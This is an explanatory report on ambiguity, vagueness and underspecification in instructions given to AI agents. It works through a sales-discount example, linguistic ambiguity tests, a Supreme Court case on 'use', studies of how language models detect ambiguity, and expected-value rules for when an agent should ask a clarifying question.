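# Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification in instructions to AI systems

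## In what three ways can an instruction leave open what to do?

People give instructions to AI systems in ordinary language, which seldom settles everything an action requires. An instruction can leave open what to do in three ways. Ambiguity arises when a word or sentence has two or more distinct meanings and the hearer has to find the intended one. Vagueness arises when a term has a single meaning but also borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Underspecification arises when the instruction omits something the action needs, though its words may be neither ambiguous nor vague. The study of ambiguity is old, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) recounts how Aristotle sorted fallacies that depend on it. All three gaps become practical problems when the hearer is an agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it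 send an email or change a price itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a sales manager types this to an agent with access to the company's accounts: "Offer customers and partners with large orders a discount." Suppose also that the company has 200 customers and 40 partners, and that 30 of the customers and 10 of the partners have orders of £5,000 or more.

The phrase "with large orders" can attach in two places, which gives the sentence two distinct meanings, or readings. It may limit only the partners, so that every customer gets the offer whatever they have ordered, or it may limit both groups. If "large" starts at £5,000, the offer goes to 210 accounts on the first reading (200 customers and 10 partners) and 40 on the second (30 customers and 10 partners).

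But the manager never said that "large" starts at £5,000. Someone else in the office might start it at £4,500, which would include 4 more customers and 2 more partners.

| What "with large orders" limits | "Large" starts at £5,000 | "Large" starts at £4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners only | 210 accounts | 212 accounts |
| Customers and partners | 40 accounts | 46 accounts |

The manager has not said how large the discount should be. On a £5,000 order, 5% costs the company £250 and 20% costs it £1,000, and nothing in the sentence favours either rate. The manager has also not said how long the offer runs, or whether it covers orders customers have already placed.

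The possible mistakes differ in kind. An agent that picks the wrong reading is out by 170 accounts at the £5,000 threshold, all of them customers, and there is no reading in between. An agent that picks a slightly wrong threshold is out by a handful of accounts near the line, and a smaller error would put it out by fewer. Compromising on the threshold makes sense, because £4,750 is a perfectly good place for "large" to begin, but a compromise between the readings would mean writing to 125 accounts, which nobody could have meant by the sentence. There is no such line for the rate. The words fit 5% and 20% equally well, so only something other than the words, such as the margin on the product, last year's offer or what the manager had in mind, can make one of them a mistake.

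The size of each error depends on the invented ledger. If 150 customers, instead of 4, had orders between £4,500 and £5,000, lowering the threshold would add 152 accounts on the second reading, and the two readings would then differ by only 20 accounts. The gaps also interact, because the effect of moving the threshold depends on the reading. With the figures in the table, moving it changes two accounts on the first reading, where it matters only for partners, and six on the second.

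### The three kinds defined

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ambiguity as a property of signs that have more than one legitimate interpretation within a language. The standard example of an ambiguous word is "bat", which names a flying mammal and a piece of sports equipment. This is lexical ambiguity, because both meanings belong to one word form. The discount sentence has the other main type, structural ambiguity, in which the words can be grouped in more than one way even if each has a single meaning. The encyclopedia's example is "superfluous hair remover", which can mean a remover of superfluous hair or a hair remover that nobody needs. Logicians use brackets to avoid this problem, but written English has no such device, so the manager's sentence can be read as either "customers and [partners with large orders]" or "[customers and partners] with large orders".

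In *Ambiguity and vagueness*, the linguist Christopher Kennedy writes that ambiguity involves uncertainty about mappings between levels of representation, while vagueness involves uncertainty about what particular terms actually mean. In the example, the nine words map onto two structures, and a hearer who knew exactly what counts as "large" would still not know which structure the manager had in mind.

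An ambiguous sentence can still be a clear instruction. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could grammatically mean that the same person keeps crashing, but no one takes it that way because context rules it out. Most ambiguity in everyday speech goes unnoticed for the same reason. An ambiguous instruction leaves open what to do only when more than one reading still fits the context.

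The usual example of vagueness is "bald". Paul Kroeger, in LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, lists three marks of vagueness, which he takes from Kennedy. First, whether a vague term applies depends on context. A young man may be tall in his gymnastics club but not at a basketball trial. Second, vague terms have borderline cases. Third, they give rise to little-by-little paradoxes. Losing one hair does not make a man bald, but losing enough of them can. "Large" is vague in the same way, since it is hard to believe that a £5,000 order is large if a £4,999 order is not.

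A borderline case stays undecided even when all the relevant facts about it are known, though it is easy to confuse with ignorance. Kroeger quotes a passage by the semanticist Gillon on the word "city", which clearly applies to Montreal (population just over a million in 1991) and clearly does not apply to Kingsville, Ontario (5,716). For Red Deer (58,145), there is no definite answer, and no further fact about Red Deer would produce one. Similarly, an agent that has not yet looked up the size of a partner's order is ignorant, and a database query will fix that. If it finds that the order is for £4,800 and still cannot say whether that is large, the query cannot help further.

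The third kind is close to something linguists study under another name. The Stanford entry calls it sense generality, where an expression has a single meaning that leaves some detail unspecified. In the entry's example, a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says "I am going to visit one of my sisters", and the hearer can't tell which one. The phrase "one of my sisters" is not ambiguous, since its meaning is clear, and it is not vague, since there is no doubt about who counts as a sister. Similarly, "aunt" does not specify whose sister she is, and "human" does not specify a person's weight.

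Sense generality alone is no defect. Poesio, in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, says that just about every sentence is unspecific in some respect. A system that stopped for each of them would almost never act. Sense generality becomes underspecification when the action needs the missing detail. The sentence about the sisters is complete as a piece of news, but "Book me a flight to visit one of my sisters" is incomplete as an instruction because an airline ticket requires a destination. Whether a gap exists can also depend on the setting, which may supply the detail. The Stanford entry observes that "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify cooked or raw; a restaurant customer who gets it raw will complain, and a butcher's customer will not.

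"A discount" is general in this sense, and in the manager's instruction it is also underspecified, because the agent cannot issue an offer without a figure. But it is not vague. Gomez Alvarez illustrates the difference between generality and vagueness in *Ambiguity* with two sentences. "I am in my twenties" is general but exact, since it is true at any age from 20 to 29 and false otherwise, while "I am approaching 30" has no clear range. If the manager had written "a generous discount", the instruction would have been both underspecified and vague, because the agent would still have no figure and would have to choose one based on a word with borderline cases.

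Generality also differs from ambiguity in what the speaker commits herself to. If either sister will do, "one of my sisters" expresses exactly that. An ambiguous sentence does not mean "either of these readings", and Poesio calls the mistake of thinking it does the disjunction fallacy. Someone who says "They saw her duck" may mean that they saw her lower her head or that they saw her pet bird, but she does not mean that one or the other happened. Likewise, the manager did not tell the agent to choose between writing to 210 accounts and writing to 40. An agent that follows the wrong reading has carried out an instruction she never gave, whereas one that offers 5% when she wanted 10% has still done something that fits what she said.

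### Near neighbours and mixed cases

Two other properties of words resemble these. The first is context sensitivity, which means that what an expression picks out can vary when only the context of utterance changes. "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it, but it has a single meaning, roughly "whoever is speaking". Given the instruction "send it to me tomorrow", a system that knows the user and the date can easily work out "me" and "tomorrow". "Large" is also context-sensitive, since a large order for a bakery is a small one for a shipyard. Knowing the type of business narrows down what counts as large but still leaves no exact cutoff. Similarly, Kroeger points out that "tall" has no exact lower limit even among professional basketball players.

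A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings, as "in" does in "in a car", "in trouble" and "in therapy". The Stanford entry treats polysemy as ambiguity between closely related meanings, and notes that some theorists class it as a separate phenomenon. As with "bat", an agent has to work out which meaning the speaker intended, but a mistake may be harder to notice when the meanings are similar.

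A single expression can have several of these properties. The encyclopedia's example is "My uncle wonders if I am parked where the bank begins", which is general (whose brother is he?), ambiguous ("bank"), context-sensitive ("I") and vague (where does a bank begin?). The word "I" also stands for a car. The manager's phrase also has several of these properties. "With large orders" attaches ambiguously, and "large" is vague. The plural "orders" also leaves open whether one large order is enough and what period the agent should check. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

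Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe the same layering in the word "harmful", which appears in many of developers' rules for AI systems. The word has distinct meanings, since harm may be physical, emotional or reputational. Even when it means emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a given remark causes it. They say that the interpreter has to select a meaning for an ambiguous term, whereas with a vague term the interpreter has to decide whether a particular case falls under a meaning already selected.

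The line between ambiguity and vagueness is not perfectly sharp. The semanticist Manfred Pinkal, whose theory Poesio sets out, treats both as kinds of indefiniteness. On his account, a sentence is indefinite if in some situations neither "true" nor "false" clearly fits it, even for someone who knows the relevant facts. An indefinite expression is one that speakers can make precise in different ways. It counts as ambiguous if they perceive those ways as separate options and as vague if they perceive a continuum. Pinkal accepts that this cannot be decided once and for all. "The Santa Maria is a fast ship" may mean fast for a modern ship or fast for a ship of her age, which looks like a choice between two options, but within either comparison "fast" is a matter of degree. His criterion does fit the discount example, which had two readings with nothing between them and a threshold that could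 fall anywhere along a range.

### Conflicting uses of the terms

The fields that study these gaps use the same words with different meanings. In everyday speech, "ambiguous" covers almost any lack of definiteness, as when commentators call American policy on Taiwan "strategic ambiguity". Cognitive linguists often use "vagueness" for what philosophers call sense generality, so cognitive linguists would call "aunt" vague. Kroeger calls sense generality "indeterminacy".

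"Underspecification" also has a technical meaning in computational semantics that is nearly the reverse of the one given above. Poesio considers a sentence that begins "A politician can fool most voters on most issues most of the time" and goes on to say what no politician can do. If every ordering of its quantifiers ("a", "most", "no", "all") counted as a reading, it would have hundreds of thousands. People understand the sentence easily, so they can hardly be listing the readings and choosing one, and doing so would be impractical for a computer program. Researchers therefore designed underspecified representations, which are single formal expressions that stand for a whole set of readings and leave the choice open until context narrows it. Such a representation of the manager's sentence would record the words and leave open what "with large orders" attaches to. In this sense, "underspecified"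 describes the program's record of an ambiguous sentence rather than the omission of the discount rate.

Papers on AI agents and chatbots vary even more in how they use these terms. Gomez Alvarez found that surprisingly few of the works she reviewed, particularly those on disambiguating words by computer, define ambiguity explicitly. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question "underspecified" if it has no single interpretation without further context. Their four types are a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an ambiguous name ("the Giants", a football or a baseball team), an unsettled perspective and an unsettled standard ("the best smartwatches"). That label would cover all three gaps in the discount instruction. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses "ambiguity" just as broadly, for five kinds of problem that include unclear goals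 and vague replies from the user. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a test for coding agents, refers to ambiguity in its name but studies missing information.

Some recent work does distinguish the terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses "ambiguity" to cover both ambiguity and vagueness, but states the difference first. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as missing information in the request and its context combined, so the same request may be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. In the discount example, a pricing policy in the agent's files that set every offer at 10% would supply the missing rate, but the manager's sentence would be as ambiguous as before.

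Vague terms are the hardest to place in these schemes, because many of the schemes have no separate category for vagueness. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, divide "task underspecification" into ambiguity and missingness. When they replace a request for an exact line count with a request for a "suitable" summary, they classify the result as ambiguity. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, another benchmark for agents, reverse the hierarchy and make underspecification one of "two types of ambiguity". They classify "Book a reasonable flight" as underspecified because the budget is missing. Their "vaguify" procedure replaces a precise detail with loose wording such as "the file", though "the file" has no borderline cases and the agent simply cannot tell which file is meant. Both ways of classifying vague terms are defensible, since a traveller who says "reasonable" may have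 a firm limit in mind that she left out, or may have no limit in mind. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) studies this disputed area between vagueness and underspecification and measures how many valid interpretations a description permits, which it calls softness. Until usage settles, a figure for how agents handle "ambiguity" may cover "suitable" in one paper and exclude "reasonable" in another.

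## How can people and models tell which kind is present?

Papers use these labels so differently that a label is little help with a new instruction, and the reader has to test the instruction itself. Linguists have tests for this. Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975) lists those then in common use for separating ambiguity from lack of specification, their term for sense generality.

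They also rejected two popular shortcuts for showing that a sentence is ambiguous. The first is to describe two ways of understanding it. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" does not specify whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, or whether she holds the post by birth or by merit, but it does not have a separate meaning for each combination. The second is to add a word that rules out all but one understanding. "She wore a white sweater" specifies the colour, but that does not make "She wore a sweater" ambiguous between white sweaters and coloured ones. An added word can narrow a general sentence as well as select one reading of an ambiguous sentence.

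### The contradiction test

A sentence passes the contradiction test for ambiguity if a speaker can both affirm and deny it of the same situation without contradicting herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "That bank isn't a bank", which is awkward but could be true of a riverside, with "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt", which is false of any family. A paraphrase often makes the two senses clear. "The goose is ready to eat but it's not ready to eat" sounds absurd until the speaker adds that someone has to cook it first.

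People can't affirm or deny an order, so they must first turn a request into a report of what the assistant did. Suppose the agent responded to the manager's discount instruction by writing to every customer but only to partners with large orders. One colleague says, "Only customers and partners with large orders got the offer." She is right on one reading, since every recipient was either a customer or a partner with large orders. Another colleague denies it and is right on the other reading, because 170 customers without large orders also got the offer. The phrase "customers and partners with large orders" is therefore ambiguous. By contrast, "They got a discount but they didn't get a discount" is a contradiction whether the rate was 5% or 20%, so "a discount" is general rather than ambiguous.

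Vague terms can seem to pass the test. Someone might well say of a £4,800 order that "it is large and it isn't", but she means that the order is borderline, not that "large" has two senses that a paraphrase could separate. A change of standard can have a similar effect. The Stanford entry suggests that "That man is tall but he's not tall" may escape contradiction if the second "tall" is stressed enough, as it might if he is tall for a jockey and short for a philosopher. Anyone testing "large" therefore has to keep the type of business fixed.

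### The conjunction and ellipsis tests

Two other tests apply a single expression to two cases at once. In the conjunction test, the speaker combines two sentences so that the suspect word appears only once. Colours can be light and feathers can be light, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a pun because "light" has to mean both "not dark" and "not heavy". A shopper who asks an assistant for "a jacket and a wall paint that are light" is making an odd request if she wants the jacket to weigh little and the paint to be pale. "Send flowers to my aunts" is not odd, even if one aunt is the sister of the user's mother and the other is the sister of the user's father.

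The ellipsis test relies on words the speaker leaves out. Zwicky and Sadock's example is "I saw his duck and swallow under the table and I saw hers too". This can mean that the speaker saw both people's birds or both people's actions. It cannot mean that the speaker saw his birds and her actions, because the missing words must have the same sense as the words they repeat.

The same test works on the discount instruction if the manager gives it to two sales teams: "Anna's team should offer customers and partners with large orders a discount, and Ben's team should too." Suppose Anna's team offers a discount to all its customers and Ben's team only to customers with large orders. No single reading of the sentence makes both teams right. But if Anna's team offers 5% and Ben's offers 10%, both have followed the instruction, even if the manager dislikes the difference, because she didn't specify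 a rate.

### Tests for vagueness and generality

The tests above were designed to find ambiguity. Brendan Gillon's *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) describes the contradiction test along with two others, a test for vagueness that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce first proposed and a test for generality from Margalit. By Peirce's test, a term is vague if the speaker's own habits of language would not have settled whether it covered a particular case, even if she had considered that case. For example, someone who says "No bald men applied" may have no settled view on whether an applicant with thinning hair would prove her wrong. If she does have a settled view and the listener just doesn't know it, the term is not vague in that case.

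The agent could ask the sales manager whether the £4,800 order is "large". If she answers at once that her department always counts from £4,500, she had a cutoff and left it out, so the agent was missing a fact. If she has to think, and might have decided differently on another day, "large" was vague as she used it. The same kind of question would settle whether "Book a reasonable flight" is vague or lacks a budget. To run Peirce's test, an agent needs the speaker or a record of how she has used the word before, not just the sentence.

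Asking Peirce's question about the discount rate confirms that "a discount" is not vague, because the manager has no doubt that 5% and 20% both count. The philosopher Kit Fine describes vagueness, very roughly, as a "deficiency of meaning", which is why he distinguishes it from generality.

One test for generality, which goes back to Aristotle, is to look for a single definition that covers all the cases. "A parent's brother" covers uncles on both sides of the family, so "uncle" is not ambiguous. "Financial institution or riverside" does not count as a definition of "bank", because it only lists two meanings. The Stanford entry notes that the result depends on how strict one is about what counts as a definition.

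Even a perfect test for generality would not identify underspecification, because that depends on the action as well as the words. Croatian has one word for a father's brother (*stric*) and another for a mother's brother (*ujak*). An assistant can put "my uncle is coming on Friday" in an English calendar without more information, but to write the same message in Croatian it has to know which side of the family he is on. The manager's instruction also lacks an end date, and a linguist could not find that gap by testing a word, because no word in the instruction refers to an end date. To find gaps of that kind, someone has to check what the action requires.

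### Where the tests fail or conflict

Much of the difficulty in detecting ambiguity comes from closely related senses. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, so the wider sense includes the narrower. Zwicky and Sadock call such pairs privative opposites. The contradiction test detects this ambiguity, since a breeder can say "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" without contradicting herself, whereas "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is contradictory. The conjunction test does not detect it. "Rex and Bella are dogs" sounds normal when Rex is male and Bella is female, because the wider sense covers them both. If the breeder asks an assistant to "list the dogs in the new litter", she may want all the puppies or only the males, and an assistant that relied on the conjunction test would miss the narrower reading.

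"In" is difficult for another reason. Saying that someone is "in therapy and the Mafia" sounds like a joke, which suggests that the word has more than one meaning. Yet "in" may have a single, very general meaning to do with containment, and the Stanford entry says that choosing between these accounts is hard. An agent seldom has to choose between them. If a user wants the invoices "in the March folder" that are "in dispute", the noun after each "in" shows what sort of containment she means.

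Results can also change with the wording. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds like a pun on "dissertation" as a set of ideas and as a stack of paper. But "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking although yellowed with age" sounds fine, even though it uses the same two senses. Zwicky and Sadock also found that tests requiring the same sense twice count some special uses of a sentence, such as sarcasm, as extra meanings, although few people would give "brilliant" a second dictionary entry for its sarcastic use. Their explanation is that the speaker has stopped meaning what she says in such cases.

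Complaints are poor evidence of which kind of gap caused a mistake, because users of an assistant complain in the same words about a wrong reading, a misplaced threshold and a badly chosen default. The restaurant customer with the raw filet mignon will say "That's not what I meant", just as he would if the waiter had misunderstood an ambiguous word. But "I ordered filet mignon, but I didn't order filet mignon; it came raw" is a contradiction, or at best a joke, so the order was not ambiguous.

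Specialists disagree about how far to trust intuitions, and Zwicky and Sadock attacked a rival test partly over this question. *Intuitions and Ambiguity Tests* (1987) replied by rejecting their criticisms, but conceded that the original paper had been unclear about generality. For controversial cases, the Stanford entry advises running many tests and hoping for the best.

### A disputed case: does trading a gun "use" it?

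A US federal statute sets a mandatory minimum sentence for a defendant who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime, but it does not define "uses". In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a defendant had used an automatic weapon by offering to trade it for cocaine.

Justice O'Connor's majority opinion relied on the everyday meaning of "use", which includes employing a thing to get something else. She accepted that firing or brandishing a gun is what first comes to mind, but said this doesn't mean the phrase excludes other uses. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the phrase does exclude them, because using an instrument ordinarily means using it for its intended purpose, and a firearm's purpose is to be a weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), he had remarked during argument in a related case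 that no one says "I use a cane" to mean that he has one hanging in his closet.

In this report's terms, the majority treated "use" as general about the manner of use. Scalia's position is harder to classify. If "uses a firearm" has a narrow sense alongside the broad one, the phrase is ambiguous and its senses are privative opposites, like those of "dog". If it has only the broad sense and readers supply "as a weapon" themselves, the statute is general and leaves out a restriction. The contradiction test doesn't settle the question, because "He used a gun, but he didn't use a gun; he traded it" will make sense to someone who hears the phrase as Scalia did but sound like a quibble to someone who hears it as O'Connor did. The conjunction test doesn't settle it either, because the broad sense covers both a man who fires a gun and a man who trades one.

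The classification mattered because courts resolve an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity. Scalia thought the rule applied because the question was at least debatable, but the majority said that the mere possibility of a narrower reading was not enough. Lawyers also use "latent ambiguity" for cases where a clear meaning applies equally well to very different things, which a linguist would usually call generality.

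Later rulings treated "use" more like a vague term, deciding case by case what counted. In 1995 the Court held that use requires more than possession. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), it held that a person who trades drugs for a gun does not "use" the gun, so under these rulings the buyer who pays with a gun uses it but the seller does not. An office assistant told to "list everyone who uses a company phone" must similarly decide whether to include an employee whose phone stays in a drawer.

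### Can language models do the sorting?

Early studies tested models on easier tasks than telling all the kinds apart, and models still did poorly. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. For each pair, annotators judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A pair counted as ambiguous if different readings gave different answers, and about 35% of the pairs were ambiguous. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" only if they are married to each other.

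The researchers then gave models the ambiguous pairs, told them the pairs were ambiguous, and asked them to rewrite the sentence for each reading and give the answer that reading led to. Crowdworkers judged the results on 50 examples. They accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts, and agreed with the dataset's own rewrites about 90% of the time. The 32% may be too generous, because some models added the conclusion to the sentence instead of clarifying the ambiguous phrase. Given "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and the opposite to the other.

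Because the prompt told the model about the ambiguity, this experiment measured whether a model could spell out the readings, not whether it would notice them unprompted. It also did not cleanly separate ambiguity from vagueness. One of the dataset's ambiguous words is "half", which may mean exactly half or about half. "About half" has no sharp limits, so part of the problem is closer to vagueness.

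A year later, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, introduced DUST, a set of 2,123 English sentences, each with a more specific counterpart. For example, "Don't spend too much" is paired with "Don't spend too much cash". In one experiment, they labelled the two sentences in a pair as underspecified and more specified, then swapped the labels, and checked which labelling a model gave a higher probability. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Mistral 7B gave the correct labelling a higher probability 74% of the time, Llama 2 65%, OPT 55% and GPT-2 53%, while Flan-T5 did no better than chance. As a control, they ran the same procedure with positive and negative sentences, and the models averaged 75%.

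In a second experiment, the prompt did not mention underspecification. Models read "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", followed by a continuation in which either Danny or Andrei had the telescope. The two continuations should be about equally likely after that sentence, and one should be much more likely after a version that says who had the telescope. But the models' preferences for one continuation were not significantly weaker after the underspecified sentences than after the specific ones. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that models may settle on one reading of an underspecified sentence, fail to find the right reading of a specific one, or both. People have default readings too, so expecting a perfectly even split may be too strict.

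Neither experiment shows whether a model can tell ambiguity from missing information. Wildenburg and colleagues count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, and in some prompts they replaced "underspecified" with "ambiguous". They also left out words like "bank" because these did not fit the paired design. The scores come from models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show what current systems can do.

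Automatic detectors can also fail to separate the kinds. In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024), Kim and colleagues had a model rewrite a query more clearly, measured how much less uncertain its output became, and classified the query as ambiguous if the drop exceeded a set threshold. This test is close to the added-word shortcut that Zwicky and Sadock rejected. Choosing a reading, fixing a cutoff for "large" and supplying a discount rate could each make the output less uncertain, so a single threshold cannot distinguish which of them the query needed.

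A model may also hold information about ambiguity that it does not use. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) reviews 2025 work that found that models' internal parameters encode ambiguity, although the models perform poorly when prompted to use this information. A detector that reads a model's internals could therefore recognize ambiguity in a request that the model itself mishandles.

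Their own experiment, from September 2026, comes closer to separating the kinds. They planted invented words in cooking recipes and simple children's stories, then trained small models with the GPT-2 design from scratch, some on the recipes and others on the stories. To make an artificial ambiguous word, they took two words with very different meanings, such as "structure" and "marmalade", and replaced both with "structalade". To make an artificial general word, they merged two similar ones, so that "mango" and "papaya" became "papango". These merged words are general in the sense that "aunt" is, though the paper calls them underspecified. The researchers planted between 1 and 50 invented words in each altered collection of text, replacing either all or half of the occurrences of the original words. They trained three models on each of 50 collections, 48 altered and 2 unaltered.

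They then compared sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" and "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade". With the "marmalade" clue, the models' internal activations (the numbers they compute as they process text) moved, in the middle layers, towards those for a sentence with "marmalade" in place of the invented word. For words like "papango", a similar clue produced hardly any movement. The models therefore seemed to resolve the ambiguous words and leave the general ones open, as a competent listener does with "bank" and "aunt". But Regneri and colleagues also suggest that "mango" and "papango" may be so similar to the models that any movement is hard to detect.

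Neither type of word lowered the models' overall accuracy in predicting the next piece of text. When the invented words replaced every occurrence of the originals, accuracy rose, and the researchers could predict almost all of the gain from the reduced variety of the vocabulary. When half the originals remained alongside the invented words, as "bat" coexists with "club" in natural language, accuracy did not change significantly. However, models were less accurate on batches of text that contained the invented ambiguous words, or the originals those words competed with, than on other batches. The general words caused no such loss.

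The models were very small, and the study covered only single words and did not include vagueness. Regneri and colleagues also did not ask the models to say anything about a word's status. None of the experiments described here had a model name which of the three gaps a request contained. A test of that ability could use matched requests with one gap each. "Today, offer customers and partners with an order over £5,000 10% off" is ambiguous because the order condition could apply to both groups or only to partners. "Today, offer partners with a large order 10% off" has only a vague threshold, and "Today, offer partners with an order over £5,000 a discount" lacks only the rate. A model that could tell the gaps apart would identify a different one in each request, and would find none in "Today, offer partners with an order over £5,000 10% off".

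## How should a system choose between discrete readings?

An ambiguous instruction gives a system a few readings to choose from. The sales manager's sentence, "Offer customers and partners with large orders a discount", covers 210 accounts on the wide reading and 40 on the narrow one. The system has to list the readings and weigh them by context. It can then act on one, ask which one the manager meant, answer separately for each, or do something that suits them all.

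Asking works well here because the manager almost certainly had one reading in mind. She may not have noticed the other, but once she sees both she can say which she meant. The agent should ask about the outcomes, as in "Should all 200 customers get the offer, or only the 30 with large orders?", because the manager knows who should get a discount even if she has never thought about what a phrase attaches to. Asking works less well if someone else wrote the instruction and the person answering has to guess too.

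Sometimes one action suits every reading. The 40 accounts with large orders get the offer either way, so the agent can write to them immediately and hold back the other 170 until it knows more. But if a company employs two people called Sam, no recipient is right on both readings of "Email the contract to Sam", though the agent can still draft the email.

### Listing and weighing the readings

A system can choose only among the readings it knows about. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, and a model may know both films or only one. The paper proposes that a model should ask for clarification when it can answer two or more readings, answer when it can answer only one, and abstain when it can answer none.

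To count the readings, their method has the model list possible answers and write a more specific question for each. For "Scarlett Johansson", that might be "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" The model then answers each new question several times, and an answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. Larger models need this check less. When the researchers asked for every plausible answer in one prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 23 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 scored 68 on a measure that rewards complete lists and penalizes wrong entries.

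Following the advice to answer when only one reading is available can give users a wrong answer that they may never notice. For example, a model with information about only the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" to someone who meant the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings a model can recognize but not answer. A model that can recognize both films should at least specify which one its answer is about.

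Their method also treats every reading as equally likely, but an agent that has to act needs to weight them by likelihood. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) get these weights by prompting a model to propose several things the user might want and to score how well each fits the conversation. The system, REVOIR, revises the scores after each reply. In the discount example, the evidence might include who received last year's offer and the manager's budget for this one.

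### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose that, given the context, the narrow reading has a probability of 0.8 and the wide reading 0.2. If the agent wrongly sends 170 discounts, the company loses £3,400, or £20 each. If it wrongly delays 170 offers, the company loses £170, because the agent can still send them later.

The expected loss of acting on a reading is the sum, over the other readings, of their probability times the cost of the mistake:

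*Expected loss of acting on A = sum, over every other reading B, of P(B) × cost of acting on A when the user meant B*

With two readings, each sum has a single term. Writing to 210 accounts has an expected loss of 0.8 × £3,400 = £2,720, and writing to 40 has an expected loss of 0.2 × £170 = £34. If the agent can't ask, it should write to the 40. If it can, it should ask when the question costs less in the manager's time than the best action's expected loss, which is £34 here.

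Decision theorists call this £34 the expected value of perfect information. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use an equivalent quantity, expected regret, which is the amount someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. They credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work on statistical decisions.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that the manager's answer is perfect. Suppose she is in a hurry and picks the wrong option 1% of the time, whichever reading she meant. Asking then leaves an expected loss of £27.54, nearly all of it from the chance that she meant 40 accounts and approved 210. The question saves only £6.46, which is less than the £10 it costs to ask. If she picks the wrong option 2% of the time, emailing only the 40 has a lower expected loss even after she chooses the 210, so the question is worth nothing.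 When she chooses the 210, the agent should therefore show her the consequence ("This will email 210 accounts") and let her confirm it.

The probabilities are also estimates, but in this example they can be rough. If the answer will be reliable, a £10 question is worth asking whenever the probability of the wide reading is between about 6% and 99.7%. The range is lopsided because one mistake costs twenty times as much as the other.

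| Probability of the wide reading | Expected loss of writing to 40 | Expected loss of writing to 210 | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £8.50 | £3,230 | £8.50 |
| 20% | £34 | £2,720 | £34 |
| 50% | £85 | £1,700 | £85 |
| 99% | £168.30 | £34 | £34 |

An answer is worth the same to an agent that is 80% sure of the narrow reading as to one that is 99% sure of the wide reading. But a system that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would ask in the first case and send 210 emails in the second. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such thresholds because developers have to retune them for each task. In its method, a model estimates how likely each user intent is, simulates the answers to a possible question, and calculates how much they would improve its final action on average. The model asks only if this improvement exceeds a penalty for asking.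 In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

REVOIR makes a similar comparison. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it against methods that aim only to reduce uncertainty, and so ask questions even when the answers wouldn't improve the action. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, those methods gave answers of about the same quality as REVOIR's, and the one based on information gain did slightly better. However, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

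The researchers also ran a version in which the user could correct a wrong answer. In tests with a smaller model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, while the other methods asked more questions. Acting first makes sense when a mistake is easy to undo, as it is for a paragraph about the wrong film but not for 170 discounts that customers have already received. Both studies used language models to play the users, so they show that the rule can work with simulated answers but don't show how well it would suit real managers.

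### Answering under every reading

In research on question answering, the practice of answering every reading goes back to *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and found that over half had more than one plausible answer. One person asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November. Systems had to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one, so that the user could see which date belonged to which event. The researchers presented this as an alternative to clarifying questions, which make the user's search longer.

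Min and colleagues use "ambiguous" broadly. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" is ambiguous in the strict sense, because two football players have that name. "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" has a single meaning, but which season is new depends on when someone asks. In a sample of 100 items, 13% depended on time in this way.

People also find it hard to list all the answers, because they may discover the second one only after a search. When two annotators worked independently on the same question, their lists of answers scored only about 61 out of 100 for agreement. Tang and colleagues later found enough errors in the dataset that they compiled a cleaner set of 100 questions.

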